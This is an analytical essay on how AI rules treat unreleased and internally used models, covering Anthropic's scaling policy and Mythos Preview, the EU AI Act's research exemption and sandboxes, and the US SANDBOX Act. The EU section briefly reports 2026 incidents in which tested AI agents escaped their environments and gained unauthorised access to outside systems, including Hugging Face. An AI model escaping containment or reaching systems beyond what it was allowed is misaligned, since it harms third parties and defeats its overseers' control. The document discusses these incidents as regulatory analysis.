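The complaint about internal use is weaker, but it exposes a larger gap. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model falls under the rule, and version 3.0 sets no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic had made it on 24 February, the discussion would have been due in late March. Publication on 7 April was on time if the company made the determination after about 8 March or never made one.

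It isn't clear that the rule covered Mythos Preview, and the author left the question open. Anthropic judged that the risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A very low risk doesn't qualify if "significant" describes the size of the risk, but Mythos Preview might qualify if the word describes the increase over earlier models. The rule also covers any model in use for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", though the author doubted that Anthropic would describe its internal use that way.

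A thread in *joanv's shortform*, on the same forum, raised the related question of whether Anthropic's February Risk Report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the report on the day internal use of the model began, and version 3.0 required such reports to include internal models with significant added risks "at the time of its publication". One participant suggested in Anthropic's defence that the extra risk might not have been clear on the first day. That is plausible, but a company can use the same defence whenever it starts using a model before it has finished assessing it.

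Anthropic made the determination itself, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Version 3.0 of the RSP required external review of a Risk Report only if the report had significant redactions and covered a "highly capable" model, a condition that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as "a very high bar". The RSP does provide for a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Such a review could establish when Anthropic reached its view on Mythos Preview and when the partners got access.

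### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the post. It amended the *Alignment Risk Update* on 10 April, but its list of changes includes nothing about the timing of publication. Most of the changes clarified which risks certain passages covered and how the company had tested its monitoring.

The company has revised the RSP four times since version 3.0. The first, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. According to the post, it changed the comparison for internal models from public models to those in an earlier Risk Report. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described the changes in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance. Version 3.2, of 29 April, expanded external review by requiring Anthropic to arrange one whenever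 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. According to the entry for version 3.3, of 26 May, the company had refined its approach to updates on individual models. The entry does not connect this change to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the refined wording. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. The policy still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model poses enough added risk. A partner programme like Glasswing would lead to the same argument.

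Version 3.4 addresses the problem of a model that enters use on the day of a Risk Report. Each report now describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would let it produce thorough reports without adding very recent developments at short notice. The change is reasonable, but a model that enters internal use just after the coverage date can now go unreported until the next report, three to six months later, unless Anthropic decides its added risks are large enough for a separate discussion.

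The policy has nevertheless made public some information that SB 53 would have kept confidential. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered a model that was intended only for internal use and was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (a later Claude model). SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, and any summary of its risks goes only to the state.

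## The EU AI Act's research exemption and the laboratory incidents of 2026

The EU's AI Act, unlike California's law, has no explicit rule for models that a developer uses only in-house. It exempts research and testing through three provisions. A company building a product loses the exemption, at the latest, when it places the product on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, has not yet decided whether the exemption covers those tests.

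### Three exclusions for research

Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model that a developer specifically builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a university trains a small model to study how neural networks store facts, and uses it for nothing else, the Act does not apply to it. The exemption does not cover a general chatbot that a chemist uses for research, because Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, keeps such systems within the rules.

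Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the work is entirely commercial. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to the excluded work.

Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model", broadly one that can perform a wide range of tasks competently and that developers can build into many other products. The definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Until then, a prototype is not legally a general-purpose model, so its developer does not have the duties that apply to such models, which include technical documentation and a copyright policy. For the most powerful models, those duties also include assessing risks, reporting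 serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

A company might try to keep a commercial model exempt indefinitely by calling its work science. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, argues that the research exemption in Article 2(6) is too narrow to allow this. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo distinguishes the two by scale and purpose, as the EU's chemicals law does. By that test, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be science, while improving the training process for the next commercial model would be product development.

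The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that scientific research under EU data protection law is a broad category that includes privately funded work. But the word "sole" is hard to satisfy, because a model that a company also intends to sell has a second purpose, however much science the company does with it.

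### Why a free beta is on the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market, meaning its first commercial supply in the EU. The examples include offering the model through an application programming interface (a connection that lets other software use it), uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's own computers, and building it into a chatbot on a website or a mobile app.

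Suppose a company opens an experimental chatbot to anyone in Europe, charges nothing and calls it a research preview. It has supplied the model for use through a website, as in one of the Commission's examples. Although the chatbot is free, the activity is commercial under the Commission's handbook on product rules, which Pistillo quotes, because the company is acting in a business-related context. The definition does not depend on what the company calls the release. The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) therefore stop applying on the first day of the preview. Article 2(6) does not apply either, because members of the public will use the chatbot for much more than research.

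Only the *first* making available triggers the duties. The company takes on no new duty when it later drops the word "preview", because the duties have applied since the beta opened.

Smaller previews can also count as placing a model on the market. According to the guidelines, supplying a model for the first time to another company in the Union to build on is enough. The guidelines set no minimum number of customers. A beta that the developer blocks in Europe would normally not count, and a release with no commercial activity behind it might not either.

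The trigger may also apply to people the legislature meant to protect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models with their papers, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may become liable under the Act. They could face the same obligations as Google or Anthropic without the staff to meet them.

The market trigger would not have given the public an earlier safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Act, developers give their technical documentation to the authorities on request, and the main document they must publish is a summary of the training data. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. If Google had made an "experimental" release in Europe in March 2025, it would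 have had more than two years to comply.

### Models that only the developer's staff use

A trained model is usually one part of an AI *system*, which also includes an interface, tools and permissions. The Act covers companies that place systems on the market or "put them into service", which includes supplying a system for their own use in the Union. But Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

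Opponents of covering internal use can use that difference to argue that a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to a market, so the duties for general-purpose models have not begun. They can add that Article 3(63) leaves the model out of the definition of a general-purpose model while the company uses it for research. Under Recital 97, which supports this reading, the duties should apply once a model is on the market. They should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

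Pistillo reaches the opposite result in three steps:

1. A company puts a system into service when it gives its own staff in the Union access to it.
2. Staff seldom work with a bare model. To do research, for example, a model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code, so the company builds a system around it.
3. Under another sentence of recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market.

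On this reading, the exemption ends when the company launches the system internally. Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on a recital. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of a different recital, arguing that a recital cannot override an article, and opponents could raise the same objection to this step. Pistillo quotes the sentence about purely internal processes only in a footnote, although it is the best evidence for the other side.

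The Commission's guidelines fit both parts of recital 97 better. Their ninth example of placing a model on the market is a company using one internally, where that use is "essential" to what it supplies to others or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that answers customers' letters with an in-house model would probably be covered, and one that uses the model to tidy its meeting notes would not.

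AI research falls between those cases. If a company's staff use an unreleased model to write code for the next commercial one, that use may not be "essential", because the company could do the work more slowly without the model. The guidelines don't specify how strictly to interpret the word. A strict test would exempt most such research, while a looser one would cover nearly all of it.

A company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how authorities will interpret the phrase. American developers could confine a model to their American offices. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, which might include research results sent to European colleagues, but that provision refers to systems and does not mention models.

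### The July 2026 incidents

An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations while being tested.

The Commission told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might constitute market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. As a general rule, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). Every company tests its products before selling them, so if testing counted as market placement, the exclusion for pre-market testing would cover nothing. The Commission has a better argument if an incident affected people's rights in the Union, as in its ninth example. It has asked both companies whether the breaches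 affected any organisations based there.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers a model that escapes its test environment, because the danger begins when the technology exists, before the public gets access.

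Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, thinks the existing text is sufficient. He argued that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, says it is "quite clear" that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models. His criticism in MLex concerns the Commission's weak powers more than the exemption, so it applies even if Uuk is right about the law's scope.

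Uuk's reading fits the reason for the exemption, since a test that stays in a laboratory endangers few outsiders. It fits the wording less well, because an agent that breaks out has not been "supplied" to anyone in the course of a commercial activity. It is also not obvious that an accident turns a laboratory test into a test in real-world conditions, a phrase that suggests the developer planned it. Lagodinsky's worry about legal certainty therefore seems justified.

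### A possible way around the exemption

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission may therefore not need to treat the escapes as releases.

That theory has some support in the guidelines. The Act requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the start of the main training run, and it treats everything the developer later makes from that run as the same model.

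If OpenAI had already released one version of a model, a new version from the same training run would count as the same model, already on the market, and Article 2(8) would no longer cover tests on it. MLex describes the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident as unreleased, but if they came from the same training run as a model already on the market, the exemption may not have applied.

The theory is weaker for a new, unreleased model. The phrase about the "entire" lifecycle comes from recitals, while the exclusion for testing is in an article. A developer could accept that it must account for the testing stage once it releases a model, but still deny that the Commission can act on a model that was never released.

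### From information requests to possible investigations

The duties for general-purpose models already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

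Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission began by asking selected developers, whom it did not name, for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. MLex reported that more than 30 developers received requests. In early September, MLex also reported another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, this time against a German website.

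On 14 October, Euronews reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises their models, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had described the requests on 9 October at a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission had convened to discuss models escaping control. She said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin also reported that lawyers doubt the Act covers testing at all.

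Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation and made no finding against either company.

### Can the Commission keep a model off the market?

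Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. However, The Next Web reported in an article on the new powers that the Commission can restrict market access.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

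Scannell is therefore wrong that the Commission has no such power, but right that it is limited. Article 93 lets the Commission request a withdrawal, but not switch off a model or block access to it directly. If the developer refuses, the Commission has to rely on fines. Scannell also doubts that a restriction would achieve much if people could still reach the model over the internet.

An internal model also has no release to withdraw, so the Commission would have to ask for safeguards instead. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union.

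### An exemption that may never end

The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) have no time limit. Most commercial models reach the market eventually, and both exclusions then end. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. But a company can keep a model in-house permanently, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered a model intended only for internal use.

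The table assumes a general-purpose model that the developer's staff use in the Union and that the developer has never supplied to outsiders. Whether the exemption ends for such a model depends on the interpretation.

| Use of the model | Opponents' reading | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before any other use | Exempt | Normally exempt | Exempt |
| Routine office work | Exempt | Exempt, unless it affects people's rights | Covered |
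| Developing the next commercial model | Exempt | Covered if the use is "essential" | Covered |

Under the opponents' reading, the exemption never ends, because the only event that could end it never happens. Pistillo's reading gives it a usable end point, the day staff start using the system for their work. Under the Commission's reading, the exemption can end when a use becomes essential, but outsiders would need the company's internal records to determine that date.

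Testing is exempt in all three columns, so a developer has reason to describe internal work as testing for as long as it can. Staff might test an agent by giving it real programming tasks and then keep the code it writes. After some months the agent would be doing ordinary work, but the company might still call the project a test. Article 2(8) sets no date on which anyone must check whether it still is one.

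The Act provides one early warning by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer can know this before training starts, so notification would put large models on record long before release. But the Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans to keep a model in-house could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission, which might then first hear of the model after an accident.

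Kwon and Casper (2026) identify the same kind of gap in several laws on advanced AI, whose unclear scope lets internal systems avoid regulation. The Commission could narrow the gap by revising its guidelines to define "essential" and to explain when testing becomes use. But those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court may get its first chance to do so if the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic and the company challenges the decision.

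## Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out hiring software on real job applicants. The Act provides two supervised routes for such tests, one inside a regulatory sandbox and one outside. The route outside a sandbox is only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

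Before selling a high-risk system, a provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) will have to manage the system's risks, document it and assess whether it conforms to the Act. For Annex III systems, these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed that summer, postponed them to December 2027.

A real-world test on either route does not count as placing the system on the market, so the provider can test the system before bringing it into compliance. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, this holds only if the test meets all the conditions of its route. A provider that exceeds the time limit loses this protection and may have put a non-compliant product on the market, even if it still calls the release a test.

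### How a sandbox works

In a sandbox, a provider can develop and test its system for a limited time before marketing it, following a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority advises on how to meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 58, sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets the selection criteria, the authority must answer applications within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing.

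According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Other testers do not get this protection. It extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. Participants remain liable for any damage the experiment causes to others. The authority can also suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if the provider cannot effectively reduce a significant risk.

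Article 59 adds a narrow permission to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. It covers systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, transport and energy, so a commercial hiring tool would not normally qualify. The provider must delete the data on leaving the sandbox or when the retention period ends.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and what both sides learned. The provider can use the report as evidence when it assesses its system's conformity, and other authorities must take it "positively into account". The report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree. The authority must still publish an annual report on the whole sandbox, or a summary of that report.

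The Act doesn't limit how long a participant may stay in a sandbox. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the period must be "appropriate to the complexity and scale of the project", and the authority may extend it any number of times. An official must approve each extension, which is some safeguard, but a participant could lawfully stay for years. Under Article 76, the authority may also exempt a real-world test inside a sandbox from the six-month limit that applies to tests outside sandboxes, and from the condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

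### A hiring system's year of testing

Article 60 sets a stricter time limit for tests outside a sandbox, which may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The provider also has no special protection from fines. Suppose a small Dutch company has built software that ranks job applications and wants to test it with two employers in 2028, once the high-risk rules apply.

On 3 January 2028 the company submits a testing plan to the Dutch market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The plan sets out the test's aims, methods, location, population, length and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, provided national law allows approval by silence.

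In February, the company registers the test in an EU database. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. The company also signs an agreement with the employers on who is responsible for what, and both sides assign qualified staff to oversee the software.

The test begins on 1 March. Each applicant receives an explanation of the test and gives dated consent before the software ranks them. Refusing must not harm their chances, although an applicant who badly wants the job may not feel free to refuse. The employers must be able to reverse or disregard the software's rankings. This is easy while a job is open but much harder once someone else has started work, so a careful company would ask recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone.

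In April, one applicant withdraws and asks the company to delete their data. The company must do so immediately and permanently, and the applicant need not give a reason. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a withdrawal does not affect what the company has already done.

In May, the company discovers that the software marks down people who have taken parental leave. If this is unlawful discrimination, it probably counts as a "serious incident", which the company must report within 15 days of learning of it. The company must also reduce the harm immediately or suspend the test until it has. It pauses the test for three weeks to correct the fault. The authority could have ordered changes or ended the test.

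The test resumes in June and continues in July. The authority's inspectors, who are allowed to visit without warning, find nothing wrong. The company has less data than it planned because of the pause.

The test's first six months end on 31 August. Before then, the company tells the authority that it is extending the test and explains why. The extension doesn't need the authority's approval, though starting the test did.

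The test continues under the same conditions from September to January 2029. A test may not last longer than its objectives require, so if the company had enough data by November, it would have to end the test then.

The test's last day is 28 February 2029. By the end of that day, the company must have stopped ranking applicants and cut off the employers' access. It can use the recall procedure that Article 60 required it to set up in case a serious incident ended the test. It must also notify the authority that the test is over and report the final results, though Article 60 sets no deadline for either.

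The employers can keep using the software on 1 March only if the company has already met the requirements for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment, which the company carries out itself for hiring software. There is no grace period after the test, so if the company leaves the paperwork until February, it will probably lose its two customers for a while.

### A second test of a slightly changed system

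The time limit applies to "the testing", and Article 60 does not address what happens if the provider starts another test. It requires no waiting period between tests and does not specify how different the second system must be. In March 2029 the company could adjust how its software weighs work experience, call the result version 2, and submit a new plan with new objectives. If the authority failed to answer within 30 days, the company could test for another year.

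The authority could refuse a repeat test on the grounds that the Act defines real-world testing as "temporary" and requires it to gather data and check the system's conformity. A third or fourth test of nearly the same software would be hard to defend on those terms, but an official would have to notice the repetition. A company could also run the next test in another Member State, where a different authority decides. That authority could find the earlier test in the EU database, but Article 60 doesn't require it to look.

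The plan must describe the population the test will cover, but Article 60 sets no maximum size, so the company could have proposed 200 employers instead of two. The article also doesn't specify whether the three weeks of suspension in May count towards the six months. Its wording suggests that they do, since it has no provision for pausing the six-month period.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

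The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives each Member State until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have at least one national sandbox in operation, which it may share with other Member States. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the original proposal, as described by the law firm CMS, the AI Office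 would have run an EU-level sandbox from 2028, but the final law sets no date for one and doesn't require the Office to create it.

The Omnibus also widened real-world testing outside sandboxes. Article 60 used to cover only the sensitive uses in Annex III, but now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets Member States permit tests of AI in products including vehicles, aircraft and machinery, if they first adopt a framework for these tests and notify the Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

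| | Sandbox | Test under Article 60 | Test under Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authority agrees to a plan | Authority approves, or in many cases does not answer for 30 days | Authority agrees to a plan |
| Time limit | Depends on the project | Six months | Six months |
| Extension | Authority decides; no maximum | Up to six months, by notification | Up to six months, by notification |
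| Protection from fines | Yes, for good-faith participants | No | No |
| Outputs must be reversible | Yes, in real-world tests | Yes | Not among the listed conditions |

Article 60a omits the reversibility condition, presumably because a car's braking cannot be undone. It also does not require registration in the EU database, so an authority might not know that the same vehicle had already been tested in another country for a year. National frameworks could fill both gaps, and must in any case ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

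### Slow progress on sandboxes

The Act requires the European Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding set of detailed rules, on how sandboxes operate. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), on 2 December 2025. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on a draft on 6 March 2026. The Commission had not adopted the rules by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Omnibus then added the governance of sandboxes to the subjects the rules must cover.

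CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* summarises the main conditions. A system could enter a sandbox only if it was not yet on the market or was undergoing significant modification. Each sandbox plan would need a timeline, so every project would have a planned end even though the Act sets no maximum duration. The exit report would not count as a declaration of conformity, so a provider leaving the sandbox would still have to show that its system complied with the Act. This safeguard is useful because customers might otherwise mistake a favourable report for official approval.

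Because a sandbox can admit systems that are undergoing significant modification, a provider could finish one stay, market its system, and return with a redesigned version. That is reasonable if the redesign raises new questions, but the authority would have to check that the provider was not using the second stay to postpone compliance.

There is little evidence yet on how well the sandboxes work. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) found that Member States' preparations were at an early stage and identified problems with capacity, coordination and attracting providers. The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes. But national authorities do not have to submit their first annual report until a sandbox has existed for a year, so a country that opens one at the August 2027 deadline need not report on it until August 2028.

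The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that providers might choose less strict sandboxes. The Act makes this more tempting because it requires the Commission's rules to give participation in any national sandbox the same legal effects across the Union. An authority could attract companies by offering long stays and easy extensions, and the other 26 Member States would have to recognise the results. The Commission could reduce this risk by setting a maximum stay in the implementing act.

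### Older systems that may never have to comply

A provider can avoid both sandboxes and real-world tests by selling its system before the high-risk rules begin. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's prohibitions still apply, as do other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which also gave providers more time to qualify for this exemption. The start date for hiring software and other Annex III systems moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason to give companies more time to comply, but it does not explain why systems sold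 during the delay should stay exempt after the standards arrive.

The exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully markets one unit in time can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If the Dutch company had sold its software to a single employer on 1 December 2027, it could have sold the same version to hundreds more from 2028 onwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that spent 2027 on a careful real-world test and made its first sale in January 2028 would have to comply in full, because a test does not count as placing on the market. Until December 2027, Article 111 therefore gives companies a reason to sell early instead of testing.

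It can also discourage repairs. If the company later found that its software treated parents unfairly, a thorough redesign might bring it under the Act, while a minor correction might not. Neither Article 111 nor recital 39 defines a significant change, so the company would have to judge for itself how much it could fix before the Act applied.

There is a case for exempting older systems, because providers designed them before the requirements applied, and reassessing every system in use would be expensive and could interrupt services people rely on. Many will also lose the exemption as providers rebuild them. That seems likely for hiring tools based on language models, which developers replace often, but a simple scoring system could run unchanged for decades and stay exempt.

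Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A private employer using the same hiring software as a city council would have no deadline. *Article 111*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases already in use before August 2027.

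## Waivers for AI companies in the United States: the SANDBOX Act, Utah and Texas

The SANDBOX Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would let AI companies operate for up to ten years without following selected federal regulations. By comparison, the EU limits tests outside a sandbox to one year. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on 10 September 2025, and it was still a proposal a year later. Utah has waived rules so that a chatbot can renew prescriptions, and Texas has created an AI sandbox with a three-year limit. The idea of a regulatory sandbox comes from the British financial regulator's sandbox, which *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025) describes as the world's first for financial technology.

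### Which rules a company could set aside

The SANDBOX Act would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify rules that the company names (AGORA, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). Almost any federal agency rule would qualify, as would guidance documents and even pages of frequently asked questions. OSTP could not waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue, as Kraus (2026) explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*.

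Some of the rules that businesses dislike would therefore survive a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models' decisions are hard to explain. But a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give reasons, so a lender with a waiver would still owe its customers some explanation. Other rules would be easier to set aside, such as the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks manage risks from quantitative models. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants to keep generative AI outside that guidance.

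An applicant must explain why it needs relief from each rule, what could go wrong and how it would reduce the risks. It must also describe a benefit, but making its own business more efficient is enough. The agency responsible for the rule then weighs the benefits against three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the bill limits to tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The list omits privacy and discrimination, though some violations might count as unfair practices.

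### One waiver from application to year ten

Suppose a company operates driverless trucks. A federal rule requires a truck driver who stops on the road to put out warning devices, so the company asks OSTP to waive the rule and let it use flashing lights on the truck instead. The Department of Transportation refuses, and the company appeals the same day. The table assumes that everyone takes as long as the bill permits and that the company signs its agreement at once.

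| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | OSTP receives the complete application |
| Day 14 | OSTP sends it to the department |
| Day 104 | The department's 90 days end, and it has obtained its one 30-day extension |
| Day 134 | The department refuses |
| Day 194 | OSTP overrules the refusal |
| Day 239 | The company receives and signs a written agreement, and the two-year waiver begins |
| 40 days into the waiver | First report to OSTP |
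| Month 13 | Second report |
| Month 23 | Third report, and the last day to request renewal |
| Years 2, 4, 6 and 8 | OSTP renews the waiver for two years each time |
| Year 10 | The waiver ends, and the company must follow the rule |

The company would wait about eight months for a waiver that could last ten years. If the department had not replied, the wait would have been about five months.

OSTP makes the final decision inside the government, although it is not a regulator. Nabil points out that it lacks the enforcement powers and specialist knowledge of bodies such as the Department of Transportation. To overrule an agency's refusal, OSTP's director must find that the company's appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns and explain in writing how the company has dealt with them.

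The director can also apply for a waiver without a company's request. Kraus observes that if the agency refuses, the director can approve OSTP's own appeal. Any company may then apply to use the waiver. This partly addresses the complaint that sandboxes favour a few selected firms, but a waiver open to a whole industry for a decade is close to a repeal of the rule.

### When an agency does not answer

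If an agency misses its deadline, the director "shall presume" that the agency does not object and may proceed with the application. The Verge Today's *Senator ted cruz ai sandbox bill* calls this automatic approval, which is slightly too strong because the director could still decline to proceed.

There is a reasonable case for presuming an agency's consent once the deadline passes. Otherwise, the agency could block an application by ignoring it, and a small company might run out of money while it waited.

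Refusing a waiver takes an agency much more work than staying silent, which requires no written response. To refuse, the agency must describe the risks, estimate how likely they are, and explain why it could not approve part of the request or ask for changes. The bill sets no limit on the number of applications, so an understaffed agency could consent to many waivers by staying silent, without examining them. The Abundance Institute, one of the supporters quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators".

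An agency's silence would also weaken later safeguards. An agency that answers must send OSTP a record of the foreseeable risks. The written agreement sets terms for reducing those risks, and the company must warn consumers about them. Without a record, the agreement might contain no terms on risk, and the warning might not mention any specific risks. The record is also one of the decisions that the bill expressly opens to court review, so opponents of a silent approval might struggle to find a decision to challenge. Requiring OSTP to write the missing record itself would solve most of these problems.

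The agency's head is supposed to be a party to the written agreement, but the bill has no provision for an agency that ignores both the application and the agreement.

An authority's silence can also start some real-world tests in the EU, but not an exemption that could last ten years.

### Renewal without a reason

The director "shall grant" a renewal unless the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach, or relevant information or circumstances have materially changed. In the second case, the company must submit a new or amended application. The agency whose rule is waived has no formal role in the renewal decision.

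A company therefore does not have to show that it still has anything to learn from the waiver. If the trucks' flashing lights proved safe in the first year, OSTP would have no ground to end the waiver in the second, even though the test had served its purpose. If the lights caused accidents, OSTP could treat that as new information and refuse to renew the waiver, but it could not revoke it before the two years were over as long as the company kept to its agreement. A company in breach gets 30 days to correct the problem, and OSTP can extend that period repeatedly.

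The director would also have only a month to review the results and decide on the first renewal, because the company's third report and its renewal request are both due 30 days before the first term ends. After that, the bill clearly requires only one report every two years.

The bill describes the products as available "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum number of users. Companies must report how many consumers they have, but nothing in the bill makes renewal harder as that number grows. Throughout the waiver, companies must also tell consumers that the product is a "temporary demonstration" that may end with the initial two-year period, even if renewals extend the waiver to year nine, seven years after that period ended.

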